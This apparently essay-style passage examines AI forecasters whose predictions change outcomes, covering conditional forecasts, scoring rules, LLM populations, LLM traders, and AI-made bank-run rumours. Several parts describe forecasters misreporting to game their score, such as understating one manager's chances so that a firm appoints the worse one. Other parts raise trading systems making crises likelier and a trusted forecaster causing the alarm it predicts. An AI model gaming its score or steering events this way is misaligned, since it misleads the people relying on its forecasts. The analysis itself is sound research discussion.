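*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasts of the form "if you do this, that will follow". Suppose a large Covid outbreak is likely without social distancing, distancing always prevents one, and officials impose it whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Any single forecast of that chance will be wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to distancing, which prevents the outbreak, while a lower one leaves the outbreak likely. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing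 and few with it, and let the officials choose.

This works if the stated conditions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. For a bank failure, the conditions would have to include how many depositors withdraw. "If 60 people withdraw, the bank will fail" may be accurate, but it leaves out whether 60 people will withdraw, which is what each depositor wants to know.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new reason to misreport, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be tested. Suppose a firm asks which of two managers would make a project succeed, and will appoint whichever gets the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% with the first and 30% with the second. A truthful forecast has an expected squared loss of 0.25 for the first manager and 0.21 for the second. To get the lower loss, the forecaster understates the first manager's chance as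 20% and reports the second's truthfully. The firm then appoints the worse manager, and her record doesn't reveal the misreport because the forecast for the first manager is never tested.

Boeken and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the person making the decision, with an added reward for accuracy. This requires knowing what that person values, and a system used by millions of people with conflicting interests has no single set of values to follow. The second is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the part of the loss that depends on how unpredictable the event is. One way to estimate this gap is to take two separate outcomes that followed the same forecast and multiply their errors, since the product equals the squared gap on average. But a bank goes through a given week only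 once, so there is no second outcome to use.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) added audits to a model of this kind and constructed a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. In practice, an auditor would struggle to find out what would have happened without the forecast.

Competition might also discourage forecasters from steering events. If each forecaster's reward depends only on how far it beats a rival, it gains nothing by making an event easier to predict, because that helps the rival equally. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise found that prices in a prediction market come close to an honest forecast when every trader is small. But two copies of one model may not really compete, and some traders are large.

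### Crowds of machines and rumours made by machines

Some AI systems now act for people instead of advising them, so researchers have begun running experiments on groups of language models that were previously run on students. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired copies of a model and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each copy remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole population settled on a single name. The researchers then added copies that always chose the same alternative name. Once this minority was large enough, the other copies switched to its choice. The share needed differed greatly between models.

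*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a trading game in which people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value, so they seem less prone to bubbles than human traders, at least when that value is easy to work out. But their strategies also varied less than people's do, so anything that did mislead them would probably mislead most of them at once.

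In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also raised a possibility close to Demski's story, that trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee didn't claim that any system had done this.

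Cheap AI-written rumours are a more immediate concern. In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed British bank customers AI-made content suggesting that their money wasn't safe. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The two firms calculated that spending £10 to spread such content on social media might shift as much as £1 million in deposits, based on estimates of average balances and of the cost and reach of advertising there.

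That figure is best read as an upper limit. People answering a survey have to pay attention to material they might scroll past on their phones, and it is easier to say you would move your money than to move it. The survey also can't show how customers would react if the bank denied the rumour or if they saw that their friends had stayed. Even so, someone spreading a rumour doesn't need to persuade anything like a third of customers. At the most fragile banks, seeing a few per cent leave might be enough to make the rest follow.

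### Rivals, distrust and a central bank that reads the forecast

In Hardt and colleagues' model, people can escape one firm's influence by switching to another. With forecasts, switching helps only if the other firm's forecast is different. The two systems Alexander consulted gave nearly the same chance of halving colds. He writes that such systems are usually well-known models such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides their research. If most forecasters are built on the same few models, perhaps no single firm could steer the public, but a mistake in one of those models could still reach almost everyone.

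Distrust of AI forecasts is probably a bigger obstacle at present. Alexander asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his movement has invested heavily. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. If campaigners believed these figures and gave up, the forecasts would help make themselves true. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he had an "uh oh" moment, but then decided that the question was outside what the systems are good at and kept his hopes. He also observes that people often repeat falsehoods that the AI system on their phone would have corrected in a moment.

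That could change if the systems keep being right. Alexander expects people to accept an 11% chance from a machine more readily than from a human expert, because the machine's estimate seems less likely to be biased or made up. Reputation constrains these systems, as Rochberg expected it to constrain presidents. A forecaster trusted for its accuracy could use that trust to raise a false alarm, but it would lose some of the trust and need to be right again to regain it, unless the alarm caused what it predicted.

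AI forecasters' money gives them less influence over events than their profits suggest. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He didn't think it could do this again, because it had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Such a trader profits by correcting prices, and would need a far larger position to move a currency.

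Institutions can also prevent a forecast from coming true. Deposit insurance works as well against a rumour from an AI as against one from a neighbour, and a central bank can read the same forecasts as the public. If it lends to a bank because a popular system has predicted a run, and the loan comes before depositors act, the prediction fails. If everyone expects that help, and the chance of a run in the newspaper's example therefore stays at 8% whatever the system publishes, then its most accurate forecast is 8% and announcing a run no longer has any advantage for it.
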